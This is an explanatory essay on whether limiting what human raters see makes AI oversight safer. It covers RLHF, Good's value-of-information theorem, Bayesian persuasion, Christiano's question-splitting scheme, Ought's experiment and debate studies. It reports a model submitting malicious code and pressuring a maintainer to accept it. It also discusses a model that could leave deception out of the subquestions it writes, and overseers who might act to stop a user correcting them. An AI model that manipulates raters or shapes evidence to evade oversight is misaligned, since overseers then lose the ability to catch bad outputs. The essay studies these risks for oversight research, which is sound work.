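# Does restricting what human raters see make oversight safer, or only blinder?

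## What can be hidden from a rater, and when hiding could help

Companies that build AI systems rely on raters, people who score, compare or approve what the systems produce. A rater might pick the better of two answers to the same question, score a summary, or decide whether a piece of AI-written code may go into a product.

Raters' verdicts also shape the systems, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Raters compare many pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. The system in training then produces new outputs, far more than any company could hire people to read. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If raters regularly make a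 mistake, the reward model learns it and training pushes the system to exploit it, so the mistake affects many outputs that no rater has read.

RLHF rewards outputs that raters approve of, and approval tracks quality only as far as raters can tell good outputs from bad. They mostly can when judging a short answer on a familiar subject, but often can't when judging a long mathematical proof or a change to thousands of lines of code. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. The obvious approach is to give raters more time, more documents, or an AI assistant. Some researchers instead propose showing raters less, because an AI system can use anything it shows them to mislead them.

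Manipulation here means communication that leads a rater to a verdict by misleading or pressuring them, without giving sound evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with some of the model's safety filters switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who was doing a rater's job, refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* records no real-world harm from the attempt. Manipulation can also be much less dramatic. AI systems can change people's minds in ordinary conversation, and RLHF will reinforce whatever wins approval, whether or not anybody intended it.

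### Four ways to show less

A restriction is any deliberate limit on what a rater sees, how much of it, for how long, or in what order.

Removing the names from job applications restricts context, because it withholds a particular kind of information from recruiters. A homeowner who tells a door-to-door seller "you have five minutes" restricts time. An exam board that gives each examiner a single question to mark across all the scripts restricts the size of the input, since no examiner reads a whole script. A teacher who marks an essay before looking up the pupil's earlier grades restricts only the order. The teacher eventually sees everything, but the old grades can't influence the first reading.

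These restrictions do different kinds of damage when they go wrong. Whoever restricts context has to decide what to remove, and can decide badly. Limits on time and size need no such decision, but they remove material regardless of its importance. The five minutes may run out before the homeowner gets to the cancellation terms, and an examiner who grades only one question can't notice that the candidate's answers to questions two and six contradict each other. Restricting the order seems the mildest of the four because it removes nothing, but it works only if the rater commits to a first judgment and doesn't drop it once the rest arrives.

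### Evidence and cues

Whether a restriction helps depends mostly on whether it hides evidence or cues. Evidence is information that bears on whether the output is right, such as the source document behind a summary or the result of running the code. A cue is information that influences the rater but has no bearing on whether the output is right, such as a confident tone or a fake endorsement. A restriction should help if it hides only cues and hurt if it hides evidence, but most of the disagreement arises because the two are hard to separate.

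The same piece of information often both informs and biases a rater. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone got each team's win record and the halftime score, and half also got the team names. The participants who had the names predicted less accurately, even though a name is surely some evidence, because a fan knows things about the players that the win record leaves out. They relied less on the statistics, partly because they preferred to bet on familiar teams against the odds. Fans who knew the names were also more confident, and in an experiment with real bets they earned less money while still believing that the names helped.

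So people can't be relied on to notice when information is hurting their judgment, and they may be no better at noticing what is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, argue that people rarely stop to ask what they haven't been told, and so assume that what they have is enough. Their experiment, with 1,261 participants, compared people who had full information about a hypothetical situation with people who had about half of it. If they are right, asking raters whether they saw enough to decide is a poor test of a restriction. A better test is to count two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a bad output or false claim that the rater approves. A false rejection is a good output or true claim that the rater turns down.

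### Why more information ought to help

The case against hiding anything has a theorem behind it. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, in a three-page note, as an answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells it, Ayer imagined someone who is thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. One can work out the horse's chances given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given that fact plus many others. Both figures are correct relative to the facts they use. Why prefer the second? Good's answer was that acting on it pays at least as well on average, and usually better. (The logician Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had one in an unpublished note.)

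An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose 70 of every 100 outputs are good and 30 are bad, and a rater wants as many right verdicts as possible. Without looking at the outputs, the rater does best by approving everything, which gives 70 right verdicts. Now add a free test that flags 20 of the bad outputs and, by mistake, 10 of the good ones. Most flagged outputs are bad, so the rater rejects all 30 and is right 20 times. Of the 70 unflagged outputs, 60 are good, so the rater approves all 70 and is right 60 times, for a total of 80. A much worse test might flag 10 bad outputs and 12 good ones. Most flagged outputs are then good, so an ideal rater ignores the flags, approves everything, and still gets 70.

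In general, let f(j, k) be what act j adds to the expected payoff through the cases where the test gives result k. A rater who looks first can choose the best act for each result separately and add up the proceeds. A rater who doesn't look has to choose one act for all the results together. And it is always true that

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will never raise less in total than one that must impose a single regime nationwide, because it can always choose the same regime everywhere. Similarly, seeing the test result before choosing raises expected value unless a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

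The theorem is about averages, so free information can still mislead in a particular case. But before seeing it, an ideal reasoner never has a reason to refuse it.

### Where real raters part from the ideal

Many sensible people still refuse free information. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to defend the principle that one should always reason from everything one knows, then addresses an apparent conflict between that principle and demands not to discriminate by an applicant's sex. An ideal recruiter would give the applicant's sex exactly the weight it deserves, which might well be none, in which case hiding it would change nothing. Leaving aside reasons of fairness, which may be enough on their own, employers hide it because actual recruiters might give it too much weight. The argument for restricting what raters see likewise requires at least one of Good's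 assumptions to fail, and several do.

The theorem's most obvious assumption is that the reasoner handles new information correctly. Ahmed and Salow list ways of mishandling it that earlier work had identified as making the theorem fail: taking a signal at face value, forgetting, wishful thinking, obstinacy and failures of imagination. The basketball fans are a clear example, since an ideal reasoner could have read the team names and still bet with the odds. Courts that keep some kinds of evidence from juries assume that jurors can't always handle it correctly.

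Evidence can also mislead when somebody else picks it, although the theorem still holds if the reasoner knows how the picking works and allows for it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make that allowance. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

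Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "high", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average. Including them lowers the estimate to 110. A large share of participants just averaged the visible numbers. Enke found more of this neglect when the numbers were harder to work with, even when the correction itself was no harder. A simple reminder to think about the unseen numbers, which anyone who restricts a rater's view could easily give, cut the neglect by only about half. An AI system trained to win approval would also not be bound by a fixed, published rule, as Enke's computer was.

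Ahmed and Salow stress that information is "free" only if using it means giving up nothing, including time and other opportunities, and this is never true for a rater. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning adviser who supplies information to someone for whom processing it takes effort. If the decision depends on one issue, the adviser should always supply everything. If it depends on several, the adviser can do better by withholding some information so that the other person attends to the rest. This is probably the most respectable theoretical argument for restriction, because it assumes neither manipulation nor irrationality. But it does assume that the adviser knows which information matters most, and that knowledge is scarce in scalable oversight.

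Good's proof also assumes that looking at evidence doesn't change whatever the decision depends on. In RLHF it eventually does, because training moves the system towards outputs that look good given what raters can see. If raters see a system's persuasive explanations, training can make the explanations more persuasive. Their scores also won't penalize the system for misreporting source documents they don't see. A restriction that works well on today's outputs could therefore work badly on the outputs of a system trained under it.

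### The prosecutor's investigation

Even an ideal reasoner can gain nothing from honest evidence if an interested party designs the investigation. The standard example is from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants correct verdicts and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full results of the investigation, but decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness.

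With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an imperfect investigation, one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees a result of "guilty" therefore knows there is a one-half chance that the defendant is guilty, and is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, and making the investigation very slightly more accurate would remove the tie. So the judge convicts 60 people out of 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed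 the investigation to get this result.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's design | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation. That fits Good's theorem, which guarantees only that information does no harm. But if the claim up for approval is "this defendant is guilty", the investigation replaces 30 false rejections per 100 defendants with 30 false acceptances. People who worry about dangerous AI outputs generally fear false acceptance, and by that standard this judge would have done better without the investigation.

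The judge could do better by requiring more certainty before convicting than by refusing to listen. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, the same arithmetic shows that the prosecutor's best design would yield about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, 30 of them correct, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. The stricter standard forces the prosecutor to design a more informative investigation. An AI system that chooses which tests to run on its own code and truthfully reports every result is in a similar position to the prosecutor. A rater might therefore do better by demanding stronger tests than by declining to read the report.

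The judge's breaking even is not reassuring. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other rules of communication would let a persuader gain more than their prosecutor, who can commit in advance to a design. But this limit on the persuader's gain assumes a rational judge. Someone who took the reports at face value, as many of Enke's participants did with their numbers, could end up worse off than with no reports.

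### A break-even rule

The following calculation illustrates how much manipulation there must be before restricting what raters see helps. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

Suppose a rater would catch a share d of bad outputs without manipulation, and each attempt at manipulation succeeds with probability m. Assume that every bad output comes with an attempt, that success always leads to approval, and that attempts work equally well whether or not the rater would otherwise have caught the output. The rater then catches a share d(1 − m) of bad outputs, so restricting what the rater sees lowers false acceptance when it raises d(1 − m).

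Suppose the restricted rater has a d of 0.6 and an m of 0.1, and the rater with the full view has a d of 0.9. The restricted rater catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the bad outputs. The full view does worse only if 0.9(1 − m) is below 0.54, so hiding information helps only if manipulation succeeds more than 40% of the time under the full view. Even if the restriction made manipulation impossible, m under the full view would have to exceed one third for hiding to help, because the lost evidence lowers d from 0.9 to 0.6.

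If the restriction removes only cues, d stays at 0.9 and any fall in m is a net gain, so it is important to distinguish evidence from cues. Hiding evidence could also raise m. A rater who can't open a source document, for example, can't check a false claim about it and has to judge by the claim itself and the manner of whoever makes it.

The rule counts only false acceptances, so a rater who rejected everything would score perfectly. False rejections have to be counted too. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, 800 good and 200 bad, and m is 0.5 under the full view, comfortably past the break-even point. The rater with the full view catches 90 bad outputs and accepts 110, while the restricted rater catches 108 and accepts 92. Suppose also that the restricted rater, having less to go on, rejects 10% of the good outputs (80), while the rater with the full view rejects 5% (40). The restriction then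 prevents 18 false acceptances but adds 40 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than about 2.2 times the harm of a false rejection. That condition is easy to meet for malicious code in widely used software, but it may be harder to meet for answers to everyday questions, where a false rejection in training teaches the system to avoid saying something true.

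## Splitting a question so that no one sees the whole

By the break-even rule, a restriction that hides evidence is worthwhile only if it prevents a lot of manipulation. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed a restriction that aims to prevent nearly all of it. A group of people would split a hard question into many small ones, each person would see only one, and the group would combine the answers into a final answer. Nobody would see enough text for manipulation to work. Christiano calls this security amplification.

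Christiano calls the people in this scheme overseers because, besides rating, they answer questions, split them and pass the parts on. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating. By cooperating he means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. A threat or a clever argument for sabotaging the group would be an attack. The definition also covers accidents, such as an odd string of words that makes someone behave badly although nobody designed it to.

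Adding more overseers doesn't help by itself. A vote among ten people protects against one person's lapse, but if all ten think alike and read the same persuasive argument, they will all make the same mistake. Christiano planned to train AI models to imitate a human overseer and let many copies work together. These overseers would be nearly identical, and a model that imitates a person well also picks up that person's weaknesses.

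### Why small pieces might be safe

Suppose we can measure how complex a query is. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single overseer, and let k_0 be the level at which queries become too simple to split. Christiano hopes that k_A is greater than k_0. If so, a group of overseers can take any query of complexity k_A or more and keep splitting it until every piece is simpler than k_A. No piece that simple can contain an attack, so no member sees one, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than k_A. A second group, whose members are themselves groups of the first kind, would take a still more complex attack to defeat. Christiano hopes that after enough rounds of this, an attack would have to be too complex for anybody to find.

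One of Christiano's examples is an overseer who fails when reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In the split version, one overseer learns only that there is a string made up of certain characters. Others see one word each and answer questions about it. Another handles an abstract description, such as "this person does not have that property". The group can work out what the phrase means although no member reads all of it. An overseer might still write the phrase by chance in a message, so he suggests that overseers vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular phrase on them.

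To define complexity, Christiano imagines producing a query at random by any method that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters or asking about something that happened to him. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the query Q. Then

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits, and each additional bit means a query is half as likely. Everyday questions are simple, but a long message tuned to unhinge its reader is complex because an innocent process would almost never produce it.

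Splitting has to lower this number. Christiano supposes that half of the time he generates a query by first drawing some other question and then picking one of the N pieces that come up in answering it. The probability of a piece Q′ is then at least

$$\mu(Q') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i),$$

where the Q_i are all the questions that could have led to that piece. "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. The piece is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total. With 16 pieces the limit is 1/32, so each piece must throw away about five bits of information about the original question.

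A piece of a question is reliably simpler only if the overseer who sees it can't guess the whole question. Not knowing the whole question protects the overseer, but it will also make it hard for them to notice what the piece leaves out.

Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition and that he expected a better one. He also pointed out that a group can go wrong even if every member behaves well. Suppose one overseer answers "What are the user's values?" and another answers "What action is best according to these values?" Both questions sound harmless, but the first answer is only an approximation, and the second overseer looks for the action that scores highest on it. That action might involve keeping the user from correcting the approximation.

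### How small is small enough

A person who writes a random query every 30 seconds during a 40-hour week produces roughly 200,000 a year, and ten people produce about two million. Christiano guessed that people who made some effort to look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. By that estimate, a modest team could check whether 100 million random queries would include an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 possible inputs (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" with 10^30 (about 100 bits), and didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. These figures are one researcher's intuitions, and the lower one seems to be based as much on what a team could test as on anything known about human weaknesses.

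William Saunders, another researcher working on the approach, converted the two figures into familiar units.

| Kind of input | 10^8 possibilities | 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

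Typical English gets the larger allowance because each word is partly predictable from the words before it.

Saunders used these numbers to separate two schemes that he thought readers were confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer gets an input and between about 15 minutes and a day to read as much of it as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether the input is the original question or an answer from another overseer, but can forward other material without looking at it. High-bandwidth oversight is much easier to imagine working, but one corrupted overseer could write a message that corrupts the next. The security argument applies only to low-bandwidth oversight, and Saunders warned readers not to assume that this version is as plausible as the high-bandwidth one.

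Because the set of permitted inputs is finite, somebody could in principle put every input to the overseer in advance, record the answers in a table, and use the table instead of the overseer. The group's work would then consist of a huge number of lookups in that table. Saunders concluded that if a task seems impossible for any number of table lookups, it is also impossible for low-bandwidth overseers. Christiano accepts the comparison. He thinks that finding a small set of questions from which people could build arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning is an important problem in its own right.

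### The translator who never reads the sentence

Christiano concedes that splitting destroys some abilities. His example, which he credits to the cryptographer Wei Dai, is translation. A fluent French translator has learned from many examples, can't explain most of what they learned, and can use it only when reading a sentence. If no translator may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the group may know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary.

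Christiano proposes to keep splitting questions anyway, which produces what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thinks this may be acceptable if enough of these overseers together can still learn to use outside resources, including dictionaries and human translators. Those resources bring back some risk of attack, but he hopes to keep that risk separate from the problem of training the AI.

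In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that the damage goes well beyond translation, because people also rely on knowledge they can't put into words to work out what a request means or how to be helpful in a particular case. An overseer who sees only small pieces will take language too literally and usually won't notice, because a shallow reader often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. Asking outside experts doesn't solve the problem, because they are open to attack if they see a large chunk and can't supply what the group lacks if they see a small one.

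In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Dai asked for a worked example using a sentence about how "some of the undisciplined children in his class" couldn't sit still, which he chose for its subtle ambiguity. The person who replied proposed splitting the sentence into two phrases, asking separate overseers for the likely meanings of each, and then asking which combinations are plausible. This finds one reading, but the respondent wasn't sure it could find the other without a very large database search. The respondent also described the whole procedure as exponentially slow, whereas a person who reads the sentence takes a few seconds.

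Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection. He replied that the scheme only has to guarantee that overseers never work against the user's control, and that ordinary competence can come later. If an AI hacks the user's bank because it didn't realize the user would object, he counts that as a failure of competence that is easy enough to avoid. He hoped that skills such as spotting ambiguity would improve as the groups grew, but he wasn't optimistic about finding a starting point that already had them.

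Dai also asked why anyone would use people who can't draw on their own understanding, since a programmer could just write the procedure down. Christiano answered that people can do far more with small inputs than hand-written code can. He put more weight on the possibility that training could turn a procedure that works but is hopelessly slow into a fast one. Another participant thought that well-informed overseers might be insecure, while tightly restricted ones might be incompetent, and was uncertain whether any compromise would be both secure and competent enough.

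Christiano's distinction between bad intentions and poor competence offers limited reassurance about raters. A rater who approves malicious code because the fragment looked fine has made an honest mistake, but the code still gets into the product. Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that its particular splitting procedure could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Both he and Dai wanted experiments, and Dai sent his post to a researcher at an organization that was planning some.

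### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

That organization was Ought, which reported its test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., 2020). An expert read an entire Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, which could be true or false as long as the expert was at least 90% sure which. The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and supporting quotes from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

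Other participants acted as judges. They didn't see the review, and they judged one step of the argument at a time. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought varied the depth of the arguments. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. Depth 2 arguments added subclaims between the claim and the quotes, and had 4.2 steps on average. The main analysis covers the 49 claims (24 true, 25 false) that had at least four judgments on every step, with 2,722 judgments in total.

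| Depth | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted. (The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of claims that the experts originally wrote.)

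At depth 2 the group made only one false acceptance, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. Rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most here because a depth-1 argument has only one step, so nothing is split. It shows almost no difference, and some depth-2 judges had more text to go on. Ought says its results don't establish whether the two depths differ.

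Even these numbers overstate performance, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' answers after seeing the data. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the researchers took a percentile of the judgments on each step and compared it with a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. For each depth, they picked the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. For depth 2, they picked the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which in practice lets the most skeptical judge on each step decide. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which seems at least as natural a choice, precision falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59.

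Ought lists other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Many judges also worked on several steps of the same argument, although the researchers excluded judgments from anyone who said this had influenced them.

For the question of restriction, the biggest gap is that no group of judges read the whole review. The experiment shows how well people judge from fragments, but not how much worse they do than they would with the full text. It also doesn't show whether fragments protect anyone, because the experts who argued for false claims tried only mildly to mislead the judges, and nobody tried to construct an attack. And the fragments weren't small by Christiano's standards. A judge could see 400 to 600 characters of evidence, or roughly 70 to 100 words, while Saunders's upper limit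 of 38 words already corresponds to the level Christiano considered pretty unsafe.

Ought hoped to move on to depth-5 arguments about whole collections of books. By a rough calculation, judges would have to wrongly reject far fewer sound steps for this to work. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps survives 41% of the time, which is close to the recall in the experiment. If every claim and subclaim in a deeper argument rests on about as many subclaims as in the experiment, a depth-5 argument has around 150 steps. Judges would then have to pass each sound step more than 99.5% of the time for even half of the true claims to survive. Requiring every step to pass limits false acceptances, since one alert judge can stop a bad claim, but each added step increases false rejections.

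A more forgiving rule would help only if the individual judgments were good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but that some pieces will probably stay hard. One of its examples is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming against its developers. Experts can disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment.

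### Noticing what isn't there

The researchers at Ought also examined each error, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. In eight of the nine false acceptances they examined, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. The individual steps were too complex in eight of the nine.

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes, both genuine, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The critic meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from remarks throughout the review, such as a mention that one of them is a college graduate. But the second expert couldn't fit those scattered remarks into a rebuttal quote, because the review could be 5,000 characters long and a rebuttal had room for only 200.

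By Ought's description, a claim like this is more than 60% likely to be true given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the quote and the full review. A judge who reasons well from the quote alone will therefore still lean towards accepting the claim, and better training in weighing evidence won't help much. Enke's participants, who saw a one-sided selection of numbers, knew the exact rule behind the selection and could have corrected for it, whereas a judge who sees two quotes knows only that somebody picked them to make a case.

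Another false claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the critic discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was visible in this case, since none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, but the judges missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote and there was no sentence to quote for a missing connection. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own, but hadn't tried it.

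Fragments also led judges to reject true claims. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film unusual without calling it unusual, and no short quote conveys the effect of the whole. Ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve false rejections. This resembles Dai's objection about translation, because the meaning is obvious to anyone who reads the passage but very hard to convey in pieces. Splitting doesn't explain all of the false rejections, since the experts' own mistakes in writing claims and choosing evidence contributed to eight of the twelve.

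People who see only a fragment of a question may not recognize that it is incomplete. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a paper on fact-checking systems that extract single claims from longer texts, argues that human judgments about whether a claim can stand alone are subjective and hard to make consistently. It also reports that missing context became apparent only after the fact-check. It proposes looking up evidence twice, once for the bare claim and once for a version with the context restored, to see whether the verdict changes. A group that splits questions could audit itself in a similar way by having someone review a sample of whole questions, but that person would be exposed to the attacks that the splitting was supposed to prevent.

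### Splitting for other reasons

Most people who have split evaluation tasks since then did so to make them manageable, with protection from manipulation at best a side effect. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. Raters judged the small steps, so they didn't have to read the book. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, count this as an early success in applying the idea to a realistic task. These raters can check whether a summary matches its passage, but they have trouble judging whether it keeps what matters for the book. In a detective novel, a rater who sees only a passage from chapter 2 may think a good summary should drop the gardener's muddy boots, even if they turn out to be a clue.

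Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, split the work by expertise. Their starting point is that a heart specialist may be able to say "this isn't a heart disease" without knowing what the disease is. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one answer option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Most of the replies will be "no". Suppose there are four options, and an AI system picks the option that the specialist rejected 10% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected option, so the system must be wrong about 30% of the time. In general, if the system avoids the rejected option a share q of the time and there are K options, its estimated accuracy is

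$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 0.7. But the estimate needs more labels than when experts supply the correct answers, about 3.9 times as many in this example.

This kind of splitting avoids the trouble with film reviews because each specialist still sees the whole question and gives up only judging the other options, and because the method chooses which option to ask about by a known rule. It measures how often a system is right overall but can't certify any particular answer. It also assumes that the specialists' rejections are correct, which may be wrong when a heart disease looks like something else.

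In two experiments from 2026, an AI model split the questions. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to divide each question into about nine subquestions and answer them. Human participants answered the subquestions where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers into a final one. Participants saw all the subquestions and the model's proposed answers, so they were less isolated than the judges in the film-review test.

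On questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than it was for people who answered without help. It was 10 points higher on factual questions that call for a web search, but almost 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from 122 difficult questions across eight datasets, so each is based on very few questions. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human raters, since people received only 0.5% of the subquestions in that category.

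On the three datasets that tested whether people could detect deception, splitting brought no gain because the subquestions left out the possible deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously while discussing gardening, the model produced subquestions about the gardening advice but none about the AI's behavior, so nobody was asked to judge it. This was an innocent mistake, but a model with something to hide could do the same on purpose. Whoever chooses the subquestions has much the same power as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who reports every result truthfully but decides what to investigate.

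In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked the model to explain how each subquestion related to the overall task. They collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items and used the most common answer among three raters for each item. With a version of the subquestion method using Google's Gemini, accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for raters without help. But on the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, accuracy was only 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. This is probably because the raters did little independent work. On one dataset of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subquestions, and raters mostly reviewed its answers.

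When Shi and colleagues showed groups of raters detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, the groups without help failed to recognize 10.3% of the plans as unsafe, and the groups that worked through subquestions failed to recognize 15.1%. The gap is worrying for safety, but the comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may account for part of it.

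## Debates in which the judge cannot read the source text

In Ought's film-review test, the second expert could reply only with short quotes. Debate lets that expert argue back. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks one. They hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

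Testing this requires experts who know more than the judge. Since 2023, researchers have usually created that gap in knowledge by asking a question about a long story that the experts can read and the judge can't. The judge sees only the experts' arguments and verified quotes, which software has confirmed appear word for word in the story. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. Most raters are in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for people who decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

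### Questions that defeat a hurried reader

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for testing whether AI models understand long texts. The dataset's creators hired writers to read texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories, and write multiple-choice questions about them. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, so they gave each one to five people who had 40 seconds with the text and five seconds to answer, and to three or five people who had no time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into a subset called QuALITY-HARD, which makes up 49.9% of the 6,737 questions. The debate researchers narrowed this subset to questions that all the unhurried readers had answered correctly.

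Most hurried readers fail the questions in QuALITY-HARD, while the majority answer of a fresh group of unhurried readers was right 89.1% of the time. This gap isn't a fair measure of how much haste lowers accuracy, because the subset was built from questions that hurried readers had failed. The even split of the whole dataset isn't a fair measure either, since the writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right.

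There is a little direct evidence about time limits. In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy was virtually the same under all three and, if anything, slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90. All three limits are very short for a story of about 5,000 words, so the pilot doesn't show how people would have done with half an hour.

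### Students with 250 characters to quote

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotes. Consultants got twice as much, so judges in both protocols could see the same amount per round. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. In total, the average debate revealed 3.5% of the story and the average consultancy 5.8%.

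Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that nobody could have scored much above 92.5%, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were wrong or arguable.

When a judge errs in a debate, they accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. In consultancies, these two errors can be measured separately. Dishonest consultants persuaded judges of the wrong answer 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected an honest consultant's right answer only about 12% of the time, so most of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

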